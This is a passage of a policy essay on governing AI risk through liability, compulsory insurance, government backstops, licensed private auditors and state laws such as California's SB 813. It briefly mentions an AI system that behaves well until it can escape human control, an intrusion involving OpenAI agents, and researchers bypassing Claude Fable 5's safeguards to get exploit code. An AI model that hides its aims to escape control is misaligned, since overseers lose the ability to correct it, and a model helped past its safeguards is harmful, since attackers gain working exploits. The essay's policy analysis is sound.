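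Suppose that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, which averages $100 million a year. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, a near miss will happen about every ten years, and punitive damages of $1 billion each time would make the developer bear the full average cost. If there are only ten near misses for every catastrophe, one will happen about every 1,000 years, and the damages would have to be $100 billion. Few companies could pay that, so most developers would again not bear the full cost of the risk. Weil uses the same two ratios and accepts that his proposal fails at the lower one. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval, as for new drugs.

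The most dangerous systems may give the fewest warnings. Weil recognises that an AI system with a better understanding of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. A developer also has a strong reason to hide a near miss that would bring a $1 billion penalty.

Courts might not award such sums anyway. They would have to estimate the probability and size of a loss that never happened. The US Supreme Court has also ruled, in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a near miss did $5 million of damage, this limit would normally keep punitive damages below $50 million.

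The Hugging Face intrusion looks like the kind of case Weil has in mind, because it did limited damage but revealed a much larger danger. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents did and for $100 million in computing power to help defend others. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report. A credible threat of punitive damages would have put Hugging Face in a much stronger position.

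### Compulsory insurance and mutuals

A judgment-proof firm won't choose to buy insurance for damages it would never have to pay, so a law would have to require it. The law would also have to require enough cover. If the developer with $2 billion in assets had to buy $2 billion of cover, a fair premium would be $20 million. Adding the $20 million it expects to lose itself, the risk would cost it $40 million, and it would still refuse the $50 million precaution. With $4 billion of cover, the risk would cost it $60 million, and it would pay for the precaution, provided the insurer could check that the precaution had been taken and lowered the premium.

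Trout proposes a narrow requirement of this kind. The few developers with the most advanced models would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including some that insurers usually exclude, such as attacks with biological weapons. Cover from a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, would not count. He argues that a broader law with limits of around $100 million would achieve little, because insurers would exclude the catastrophes and the largest developers would use their captives.

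A government can't require companies to buy insurance that nobody sells. Based on what insurers told him, Trout expects a few of them to offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. He thinks the market would probably fail for cover well above $500 million. At 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which is about 0.4 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue but more than many start-ups earn.

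This is why Trout prefers a mutual owned by the developers. He regards a joint pool of insurance companies as second best, partly because it would charge more. Members of a mutual have a reason to watch one another, because each pays for the others' accidents. They also understand the technology and could lend the mutual their engineers.

A mutual insurer with five members can't spread risk well. If each member has a 1 per cent chance a year of causing $10 billion of harm, the mutual needs $500 million a year in premiums to cover claims on average, and a single accident would use up 20 years of premiums. If the accident came early, the members would have to make up the shortfall just as it was turning customers against all of them.

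The members of a mutual insurer might also agree to be lax. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a firm's care by its industry's normal standard. Trout warns that an insurer covering the whole industry could then save money by keeping that standard low, and he concludes that mutuals work better under strict liability.

American nuclear utilities, which have a mutual insurer, were willing to cooperate. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) found in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* that the utilities generally accepted the idea of a joint fund to pay for dismantling reactors. But most utilities at the time had a local monopoly, so they lost no customers by helping one another. AI developers in a mutual would have to share what they know about their own weaknesses with their closest rivals.

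### Government backstops

In a *backstop*, a government promises to pay for losses above a certain level so that private insurers will cover losses below it. In 1957, American insurers would provide only $60 million of cover for a nuclear accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the government added $500 million at low rates and capped the total that victims could claim at $560 million. Today, each operator buys private insurance, all the operators contribute after a larger accident, and the government provides a backstop for losses beyond both.

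Terrorism led to similar schemes. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, abandoned the British market after IRA bombings in London in 1992 and 1993, so the British government helped set up a mutual called Pool Re. In the United States, ordinary business policies included terrorism at no extra charge until the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices. The price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Some construction projects stopped because banks would not lend without insurance. In 2002 Congress created a backstop under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act.

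CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for AI losses but to wait for better data on incidents before using it. It favors a layered structure like that of the nuclear scheme, and quotes a sketch from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* in which private insurance covers the first $500 million or so and an industry fund covers losses up to the low tens of billions. CSIS argues that the backstop will cost nothing if private insurers manage without it. That is too optimistic, because a promise to pay can make developers less careful before anyone claims on it.

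A richer developer, with $30 billion in assets and the same 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, could pay for all of that harm, so without a backstop it would take the $50 million precaution. The table shows how three kinds of backstop would change that. Under each, the developer bears the first $500 million, directly or through a fair premium.

| Who pays for the other $9.5 billion | Average cost to the developer | Does it pay $50 million for the precaution? |
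|---|---|---|
| The developer (no backstop) | $100 million | Yes |
| The government, free of charge | $5 million | No |
| Five developers, in equal shares | $24 million | Only if the others insist |
| The government, for a premium based on risk | $100 million | Yes |

A free backstop therefore leads a developer that would have taken the precaution to skip it. It does less harm when the developer has only $2 billion, because that developer would have refused the precaution anyway. Sharing the loss among five developers also weakens the risk-taker's incentive to be careful, but the other four would bear $76 million of the average cost, so they have good reason to make the risk-taker pay for the precaution. Their incentive to do so is the best argument for putting an industry fund below the government's layer.

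*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that the American terrorism insurance scheme works as a subsidy and cites evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. Trout replies that governments are already exposed to catastrophes, since they can't credibly refuse to help afterwards, and some developers may be counting on that help. An explicit backstop at least lets the government charge for its help and set conditions.

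*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) questions whether the public should underwrite private technology at all when its public benefit is less clear than that of vaccines or energy. Many victims could also live in other countries, where a national backstop might not compensate them.

A government would also have to define which disasters qualify. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years arguing over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They settled in January 2024. A law that covered "catastrophic AI failure" without defining it would invite similar disputes.

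AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising the money from investors instead, through catastrophe bonds. These pay investors well, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Alphabet has already used such bonds to insure against earthquakes. They could bring in far more capital than insurers have, but would make AI safer only if investors could tell which developers were riskier and charged them more.

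### Whether nuclear insurers judged the risk better

A government that charges for a backstop has to know the odds of a disaster. Trout argues that private insurers are better at judging them. He reports that insurers' premiums implied one serious nuclear accident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while an official study in 1975 estimated one in every 20,000. Later accident data were much closer to the insurers' figure. For $1 billion of cover for one reactor, a fair premium would be $2.5 million a year on the insurers' figure and $50,000 on the official one.

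The comparison favors the insurers, though, because they had already seen a reactor core partly melt at Three Mile Island, while the official experts published their estimate before that accident. Trout cites the figure of 1 in 400, from Chernick and colleagues, as evidence of how accurate insurers already were in the 1970s, but Chernick and colleagues worked from the premiums of 1981, two years after the accident.

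*Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) provides a fairer test. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, used insurers' premiums to estimate the odds of an accident for a hearing on the Three Mile Island plant itself. Insurers charged $1,000 a year for each extra million dollars of cover at the top of their range, and about 58 per cent of that, or $580, was available for claims. This implies an accident about once in 1,700 reactor-years.

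The 1979 accident was smaller, with $25 million in claims for damage outside the plant. For an accident of this size, the same premiums implied odds of about 1 in 1,060 per reactor-year, and the official study implied 1 in 33,000. The accident happened after roughly 500 reactor-years, so the insurers had underestimated the risk by a factor of about two, and the government by a factor of about 66.

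So Trout is right that the insurers were closer, but a single accident can't show how accurate they were. The premiums also may not have been real estimates of risk. The manager of the insurers' pools said no company would commit its money for less than $1,000 per million, which suggests that the price was a minimum. The figures stop at $95 million, the most that insurers would cover in 1973, so they don't show how well insurers judge the risk of a true catastrophe.

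Despite the insurers' experience since 1957, the American nuclear liability pool's maximum coverage has not risen substantially after inflation. Reitze and Rowe (1987) complained that nuclear liability insurance gave "only the illusion of coverage", and suggested that the utilities set up their own fund to pay victims more fully and quickly.

### Who made nuclear power safer

Serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90 per cent, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. The liability pool, American Nuclear Insurers, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and charges more for those it rates as riskier. This is much closer to what advocates want for AI than anything AI insurers do now.

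But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, also licenses and inspects every plant. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up their own body to inspect one another's plants. The insurers' ratings tend to agree with the findings of both, which suggests the ratings are sensible. That agreement doesn't show that the insurers found problems the others had missed, and Trout cites no study that separates their effects. The regulator probably deserves more of the credit, because its rules bind every plant and it can shut one down. The insurers can charge a bad plant more or refuse to cover it, but that threat is strong mainly because the law requires the insurance.

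The owners also had a strong reason to avoid accidents apart from liability. *Coping with nuclear power risks* argues that a utility's interest in protecting its plant generally coincides with the public's interest in safety. At Three Mile Island, claims for damage outside the plant came to $25 million, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion, and the reactor never ran again.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

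An AI developer has much less of its own property at risk in an accident than a nuclear operator does. If its model helps a criminal attack a power grid, the developer may face lawsuits, lose customers or receive a government order, but its model and data centres are undamaged. Liability and regulation therefore have to provide more of the incentive for safety than they did for nuclear power.

CSIS points out that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, and that an accident at one is a single local event. Companies have built AI models into millions of products and business processes, so one fault could cause losses in thousands of them at once. The nuclear scheme would suit such losses poorly because it could take years to establish which losses the model had caused.

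The comparison with nuclear power fits better when a model escapes from its developer or helps someone make a weapon. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, fewer than have run American reactors, and an inspector could visit all of them. Trout's narrow insurance requirement is meant for cases like these, but it would do little about open-weight models, which neither the developer nor an insurer can control after release.

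Weil also objects that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to ensure that a very advanced AI system does what people want. A nuclear insurer can check a plant against a list of precautions that work, and can use what it learns for decades because reactors change slowly. An AI insurer has no such list for the worst risks, and the developer may replace the model within months.

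## Private regulators licensed by government

An insurer has no reason to charge for harm that will never lead to a claim, and an auditor can't examine a developer that refuses access. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that government solve both problems and leave the technical work to private firms. Government would decide what results it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch between them.

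A licensed private regulator would have more power than an ordinary auditor. It could write technical requirements, monitor a company's systems with its own software and, with the government's authorisation, collect fines. Regulators are meant to compete for clients on cost and efficiency rather than on how well they protect the public, because each would have to meet the government's targets to keep its licence.

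Clark was at OpenAI when the two first proposed this and now works at Anthropic, which would have to buy these services and so has a stake in how they are designed. Anthropic has come to favour compulsory oversight. In 2024 it wanted government, industry and academics to develop outside testing by trial and error. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory tests by qualified third parties, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

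### The technical and democratic deficits

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments have a *technical deficit*, because legislators and officials struggle to turn general aims into technical requirements fast enough for AI. A law can ban discriminatory hiring software, but somebody still has to decide which data to test and what result counts as a pass.

Governments usually leave such details to industry standards bodies. This creates a *democratic deficit*, because private engineers then settle questions of value that elected governments should answer. The private Franklin Institute developed safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, and these didn't need a vote because everyone agreed on the goal of preventing explosions. People disagree much more about what makes hiring software fair, but the international standards organisation, ISO, has published a report offering statistical measures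 of bias, a matter that judges and juries normally decide under discrimination law. The public also can't easily check such documents. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for ISO's first 14 AI standards, under a licence that forbids sharing them.

These standards may not fix the technical deficit anyway. ISO 42001, the management standard that Microsoft accepts from its suppliers, requires a company to set objectives such as fairness but lets the company decide what they mean and how to measure them.

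China's experience suggests that a government can write precise requirements. Its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by 2024 its national standards body had turned them into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. But developers compile the question banks themselves, and Hadfield and Clark point out that nobody knows how the tests affect the quality and cost of the models. The harder part of the technical deficit may be finding a test that measures the right thing.

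### One example, from target to penalty

Hadfield and Clark describe how their scheme could reduce the risk that terrorists use AI to make biological weapons. Government would announce a date by which developers of the most advanced models must hire a licensed testing company. It would also set the target of "high confidence" that a model doesn't make it easier for terrorists to produce dangerous toxins. A group of experts would decide what counts as high confidence and which testing companies qualify for a licence.

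Suppose a developer hires one of these companies, and the company's testers get its new model to explain how to produce a toxin. The testing company could order the developer to fix the model and resubmit it, and could fine the developer for releasing it without doing so. Government experts would check the testing company's work, perhaps by attacking models it had passed. If they kept finding dangers it had missed, they could suspend or revoke its licence, and its clients would have to hire a competitor.

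Self-driving cars, another of Hadfield and Clark's examples, have a target that is much easier to check. Government could count the crashes among each regulator's clients and compare the rates. But biological attacks are so rare that a bad testing company's record would probably look the same as a good one's, so the experts would have to judge the tests themselves. That takes technical skill that government is assumed to lack, and Hadfield and Clark accept that government would still need to recruit more of it.

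The scheme could also work across borders. In an example about facial recognition, seven private regulators use three methods. Canada licenses all seven, Japan licenses the first six, and the United Arab Emirates licenses the last four. A company that hires the fourth regulator can sell in all three countries, even though each country sets its own targets for how well the technology must work for different groups of people. Governments would not have to agree on one set of rules, which they have often failed to do.

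### Whether private regulators would be too lenient

If AI companies choose and pay their regulators, they may choose the most lenient. Suppose that a private regulator makes $1 million a year from each client and could win four more clients by being lenient. Losing its licence would cost it $40 million in future profits. Leniency would be profitable unless government had at least a 10 per cent chance each year of discovering it and revoking the licence.

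Hadfield and Clark recognise this risk and rely on government to counter it by measuring results and making the threat of losing a licence credible. They expect rival regulators to help, because each would gain by exposing a competitor that cheats. They also argue that government would have less to oversee, with five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 AI companies.

That last argument doesn't hold for the most advanced models, because only a few companies develop them and government might have to watch as many regulators as developers. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition among regulators is hard to sustain when there are only two or three companies to regulate. With so few regulators, government might also hesitate to close one that half the industry depended on, and the regulators would be aware of that reluctance.

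Hadfield and Clark give two warnings from other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were largely safe from lawsuits over their mistakes. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing certify much of its own work and had too little money to supervise it properly. Hadfield and Clark blame poor government oversight for both failures, and say their scheme can't work if government is unwilling to oversee it. The scheme therefore depends on a government that is both skilled and determined, and such a government could probably also regulate AI companies directly.

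Changing who pays would address the problem closer to its cause. The Gujarat trial supports this approach, since auditors became far more honest once they no longer depended on the factories they inspected. Anthropic has suggested that government or a pooled fund could pay evaluators, so that none depends on a particular developer. Hadfield and Clark would instead have each company pay its own regulator, which saves public money but still tempts the regulator to be lenient with the company.

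### How government should pay regulators

Bova and two co-authors, who advise against paying auditors for each violation they find, designed their model for private regulators of this kind. The model uses evolutionary game theory, so its 50 regulators and 50 AI companies mostly copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something new.

Each regulator first decides whether to be thorough or superficial. A thorough regulator catches 60 per cent of careless companies, while a superficial one catches none, but the thorough regulator spends 1 unit more on each company it oversees.

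The companies, unlike government, can see how thorough their regulator is. They then race in pairs to build an AI system worth 100. Suppose a careful company needs a year and spends 1 on safety. A careless company needs only eight months, but has a 60 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys its gain. If the regulator catches a careless company, that company must slow to half a careful company's speed, which leaves it a one-in-three chance of winning.

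The table shows a company's average gain per year, apart from a small income that makes no difference to the results.

| Regulator | Company | Gain if its rival is careful | Gain if its rival is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial | Careful | 49 | −1 |
| Superficial | Careless | 60 | 30 |
| Thorough | Careful | 49 | 39 |
| Thorough | Careless | 44 | 19 |

Under a superficial regulator, a company does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so both end up with 30 when they could have had 49. Companies learn to be careful only when their regulator is thorough, because being careful then leaves them better off.

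Government could pay a regulator a bounty of 1.2 for each careless company it catches. Or it could pay the regulator 1.2 for every company it oversees, and take the money back if it misses a careless one. Bova calls the second scheme a vigilant incentive. The next table shows what a regulator earns per company under each scheme, after the cost of being thorough.

| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, superficial | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, superficial |
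|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always careless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The first row shows why bounties fail. A thorough regulator has no careless companies left to catch, so it loses the 1 it spent, and a larger bounty wouldn't help. Regulators learn to be superficial, and companies go back to being careless. Bova warns that reputation can act as a hidden bounty if a regulator wins new business mainly by exposing careless companies.

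The vigilant payment rewards the thorough regulator for deterring carelessness. In the first row, this works as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of being thorough. But the second row shows that if companies become careful out of habit, a superficial regulator earns 1.2 and a thorough one only 0.2. Regulators then start to cut corners, and some companies become careless again.

Bova also compares this market with a government that inspects companies itself and catches the same 60 per cent. The government prevents more carelessness, since it never cuts corners. But it slows companies down even when the danger is small and speed is worth the risk. Private regulators tend to give up in such cases, because they can't deter the companies and so don't get paid. Bova therefore prefers the market when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. This result depends on assuming that government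 can never relax its inspections. It also matters less if accidents badly harm outsiders, because overregulation is then a smaller concern.

The main objection to Hadfield and Clark's scheme is that lenient regulators could attract more clients. The model leaves this out, because its companies neither choose nor pay their regulators. Bova acknowledges that real companies would probably pay more to a regulator they expected to judge them favourably. The scheme also needs government to discover what regulators miss, which it always does in the model. The model is good evidence against bounties, but it doesn't show that vigilant payments would be enough to keep regulators honest in a real market.

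### Legal protection for companies that opt in

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes voluntary oversight of AI developers. A private body licensed by government would check that a developer took more care than the law normally requires. Developers that met this standard would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. If a criminal used a certified model to commit fraud, the victims could sue the criminal but generally not the developer.

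Ball prefers several competing private bodies to a single government regulator, partly because lawyers, doctors, teachers and other groups threatened by AI could lobby a central regulator to restrict AI. The regulator could, for instance, require a licensed professional to review an AI system's work. Ball also doubts that Congress would pay for good oversight. The agency that enforces export controls on AI chips has lacked money and modern computers even though both parties support its work. A neutral private body could also pass safety information between developers, who might break competition law if they shared it directly.

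Ball's posts when writing this included one at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored a similar California bill, SB 813. Fathom hoped to become one of the certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

The first version of that bill went much further than Ball's proposal. If a certified AI system injured someone or damaged property, nobody would have been liable unless they had caused the harm intentionally. The committee gave the example of a taxi company that notices serious faults in its certified self-driving software but sends the cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not successfully sue the taxi company or the developer.

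Protection this broad would weaken much of the market pressure described so far. Suppose a certified model does $10 million of harm a year, and $2 million of extra monitoring, which the certificate doesn't require, would cut the harm to $4 million. A developer liable for all the harm would pay for the monitoring because it would save $6 million in damages, but a developer with immunity would save nothing by doing so. Its liability insurer would have no claims to pay, and so no reason to demand the monitoring.

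A weaker form of protection does less damage. The law could presume that a certified developer took due care but let victims prove otherwise. If victims succeeded in half of cases, the monitoring would still save the developer $3 million and be worth buying, but it would not be worth buying if they succeeded in fewer than a third.

Ball's protection covers only misuse by customers, so developers would remain liable for accidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion, which involved no customer. But misuse could cause some of the worst harm from AI, and a criminal is much less likely than a developer to be able to pay the victims. Ball agrees that any sound system must make developers bear a meaningful share of the harm their products do to others. The certifier's requirements would therefore have to replace the incentive to prevent misuse that the protection removes.

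That is possible where lawsuits deter very little, for example when the harm would be too great for the developer to pay for. But few developers will accept strict oversight in exchange for protection from lawsuits they don't expect to lose. If a legislature strengthened liability, more developers would opt in, and more victims would lose claims they could have won. Compulsory oversight avoids this problem because government doesn't have to offer companies anything in return for taking part.

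A careful developer may not need special protection. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that courts may already treat voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care. The Consumer Attorneys of California made the same point against the bill, arguing that a company could tell the court it had followed a certifier's good standards, and that victims shouldn't lose their rights because of poor ones.

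### California's two laws

The bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, gradually gave up the legal protection.

| Version of SB 813 | Who designates the private bodies | Effect of their approval or audit in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | A complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | Attorney general | A presumption that the developer took due care, which victims can challenge |
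| Signed on 9 September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Evidence that is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 together with a companion bill, AB 1405. SB 813 creates independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The bill's text gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply, what qualifies them and when they can lose their status (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). No IVOs have been designated yet because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

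Under the law's explicit terms, no AI company has to hire an IVO, and failing to meet one of an IVO's standards does not by itself make a company liable. Customers or insurers may still insist on an IVO's assessment. California has adopted Hadfield and Clark's idea of licensing, but without compulsory oversight or any target for how safe AI should be.

A company can pay market rates to the IVO that assesses it, but the fee can't depend on the result. This stops the company from buying a good report, but the IVO could still worry that it will lose the next contract if its report is harsh. The agency will also have to decide which other financial ties are acceptable. For example, OpenAI gave METR $400,000 in free computing credits for its investigation.

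An IVO can lose its status for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity, among other reasons. The 2025 bill would also have let the attorney general remove a certifier if a system it had certified did significant harm. The final law has no such clause, although the agency could treat a missed danger as a sign of incompetence. The change matters because in Bova's model the threat of a penalty for missed dangers is what makes regulators thorough.

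AB 1405 puts firmer duties on auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit without joining a state registry, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can't check their own work, or negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. A firm can't assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, had a major role in the work being audited. Anyone can report misconduct to the state, which can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to correct the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead of some of these.

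The registry may get little use at first. As of July 2026, no California law required an independent audit of an AI system, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company that hired it, and neither law requires anyone to publish the findings. An insurer or customer that wants to compare two developers will have to ask each for its report, and a developer with a bad report can refuse.

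Opposition to SB 813 narrowed as the bill's legal protection shrank. In April 2025 the opponents included consumer lawyers and children's advocates as well as business groups. By July 2026 the registered opponents were all business groups, including TechNet, a technology trade association. The California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, and doubted that the seven-member commission then in the bill would have the expertise to set standards for every industry. The final law dropped the commission. Supporters included Fathom, the Omidyar Network, Oakland Privacy and the Alliance for Secure AI, which liked that the bill didn't put technical requirements in a statute, where they could soon become obsolete.

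Oakland Privacy and the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, also supported AB 1405, while industry associations such as TechCA opposed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*. The auditing firm BABL AI, which like Fathom could gain business from the scheme, testified for an earlier version of the bill. In a joint letter against AB 1405, TechNet, TechCA and two other business groups called the current AI auditing system "virtually non-existent". That is a good reason not to make audits compulsory immediately, but also a reason to set standards for auditors.

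### Illinois, other states and Congress

Illinois made audits compulsory through the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The Act requires developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The auditor can see any material it reasonably needs, state officials can read its report, and the developer must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

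The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has obeyed the act, which mainly requires it to write, publish and follow its own plan for preventing catastrophes. A developer could therefore pass the audit by following a weak plan. Customers and insurers would still learn more than they do now, because someone outside the company would have checked whether it did what it promised.

The Great American AI Act, the draft federal bill of June 2026, comes closer to Hadfield and Clark's scheme. A federal centre would license IVOs, and the largest developers would have to keep one under contract and have it check them twice a year. The IVO would judge whether a developer's safety plan was adequate and whether the developer followed it. The centre could suspend or revoke an IVO's licence and refer developers to the attorney general.

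| Scheme | Must developers hire a verifier? | Who approves the verifier? | What does the verifier check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's proposal | Yes | Government | Whether the company meets the government's targets |
| California | No | A state agency | The risks of an AI system, by methods the verifier proposes |
| Illinois | Yes, once a year | The developer chooses an independent auditor | Whether the developer complies with the act and its own plan |
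| Federal draft | Yes, twice a year | A federal centre | Whether the plan is adequate and the developer follows it |

Only Hadfield and Clark would have government set the level of safety. Under the federal draft, private IVOs would have to decide what makes a plan adequate, unless the centre's guidelines defined this. That would leave part of the democratic deficit in place.

Virginia has ordered a legislative commission to recommend how to license IVOs, and lawmakers could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Ohio has an IVO bill, HB 628, and Connecticut has proposed a pilot programme. TechNet complains that developers could face different and even incompatible definitions of good practice in each state. Hadfield and Clark's facial recognition example suggests a remedy, in which one verifier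 holds licences in several states. A developer could then use a single assessment in all of them, but only if the states accepted the same tests.

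## Markets and direct regulation compared

Premise 6 is that market terms adjust faster than law. CSIS calls cyber insurance "the only regulator that operated at the speed of the technology". But insurers can stop covering a new technology much faster than they can learn which precautions make it safer.

### Stopping quickly and learning slowly

| Action | How long it took |
|---|---|
| American insurers' AI exclusions | Standard wording took effect in January 2026, and by April state commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of requests to exclude AI |
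| Cyber insurance | About 20 years from the first narrow policies to a mature market |
| The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Proposed in April 2021, now due to apply from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 813 on AI auditors | First version in March 2025, signed in September 2026, in effect from January 2027 |
| US export controls on two Anthropic models | Less than five hours from order to shutdown |
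| California's ban on Waymo's driverless cars on freeways | Six days after the first of two incidents |

The quick actions all stopped something, and none required knowing how to make AI safer. The European rules show how slow legislation can be. The law that postponed them came into force only six days before their original deadline, although other parts of the AI Act, such as its bans on certain uses, have applied since February 2025.

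Even an exclusion takes time to reach customers, because an insurer usually has to wait until a policy renews to add it. If renewals fall evenly across the year, a clause ready in January reaches half the customers by July and the rest by the following January.

Insurers can take more than a decade to learn how to price a new risk. CSIS reports that the first cyber underwriters, in the late 1990s, offered little cover because they knew so little about the risk, and that they got enough data to price it properly only after major breaches at companies such as Target and Equifax between 2013 and 2017.

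Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 companies whose AI agents make payments, and half of them have a person check large transfers. If the check cuts the yearly chance of a loss from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the insurer should expect about 20 claims a year from the companies without it and 10 from the companies with it. That gap could be luck, but 60 claims against 30 after three years would be fairly convincing evidence that the check works. If agents change so much each year that old claims are a poor guide to new agents, however, the insurer can't combine three years of claims. An insurer with only 200 such customers would expect two claims against one each year, and would learn almost nothing from them.

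Attackers now move too fast for a yearly renewal or a new statute to keep up, though an emergency order might. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026.

### The order that switched off Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff, from using either model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everybody off.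 Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59 pm.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known case in which the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model. The government could act within hours because it already had the legal power. If it had needed a new statute, the model might have been obsolete before Congress voted.

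Establishing whether the order made sense took longer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an attack. When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day, after a 19-day absence.

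Anthropic has an obvious interest in showing that the danger was small. But if its account is right, the government stopped something before it understood the risk, much as insurers have done with exclusions.

Premise 6 is therefore true of ordinary legislation but not of governments that already hold emergency powers, and it is true only of changes in terms. Neither insurers nor governments have yet shown that they can quickly learn which precautions make AI safer.

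### Who has better information

Insurers may now know less than the US government about the most advanced AI models, although advocates of markets usually assume that private parties know more than officials. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models because they are so good at finding software flaws, and Gallagher Re concluded that such restrictions leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, under a voluntary scheme President Trump created in June 2026, developers can offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Anthropic has also promised officials early access to its safeguards for testing.

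Insurers and customers are probably better placed than regulators to oversee ordinary uses of AI. A hospital's insurer already has a reason to visit and can ask how doctors use a diagnostic tool. A government agency would have to inspect thousands of hospitals to learn the same thing.

Another advantage of government is that it can collect reports from companies whether or not anyone has made a claim. Insurers hear about few near misses, because near misses don't lead to claims. Illinois now requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. CSIS also wants a voluntary national database modelled on the one NASA has run for aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers send in tens of thousands of reports of near misses every year, because the system removes their names and gives them some protection from punishment.

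### When a price works better than a limit

Besides imposing strict rules or leaving everything to private firms, a government can set a price, such as a tax on harm or a payment for safety, and let firms decide how to respond. In "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a price is better than a fixed limit if firms know their costs and the regulator doesn't.

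Suppose a regulator wants developers to run safety tests, and each block of tests costs 2 more than the one before. At the level of testing the regulator has in mind, it expects one more block to cost 10 and to prevent harm worth 10. It could require exactly that level, or it could pay developers 10 per block and let them choose how many to run. The true cost of that additional block will be either 12 or 8, with equal chances, and only the developers will know which.

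If the last planned block costs 12, developers who receive 10 per block will run one fewer, because that brings the cost of the last one down to 10. If it costs 8, they will run one more. The table shows whether this flexibility benefits society.

| | Benefit falls by 1 with each block | Benefit falls by 5 with each block |
|---|---|---|
| Cost is 12, so developers run one block less | Saves 11 and gives up 10.5, a gain of 0.5 | Saves 11 and gives up 12.5, a loss of 1.5 |
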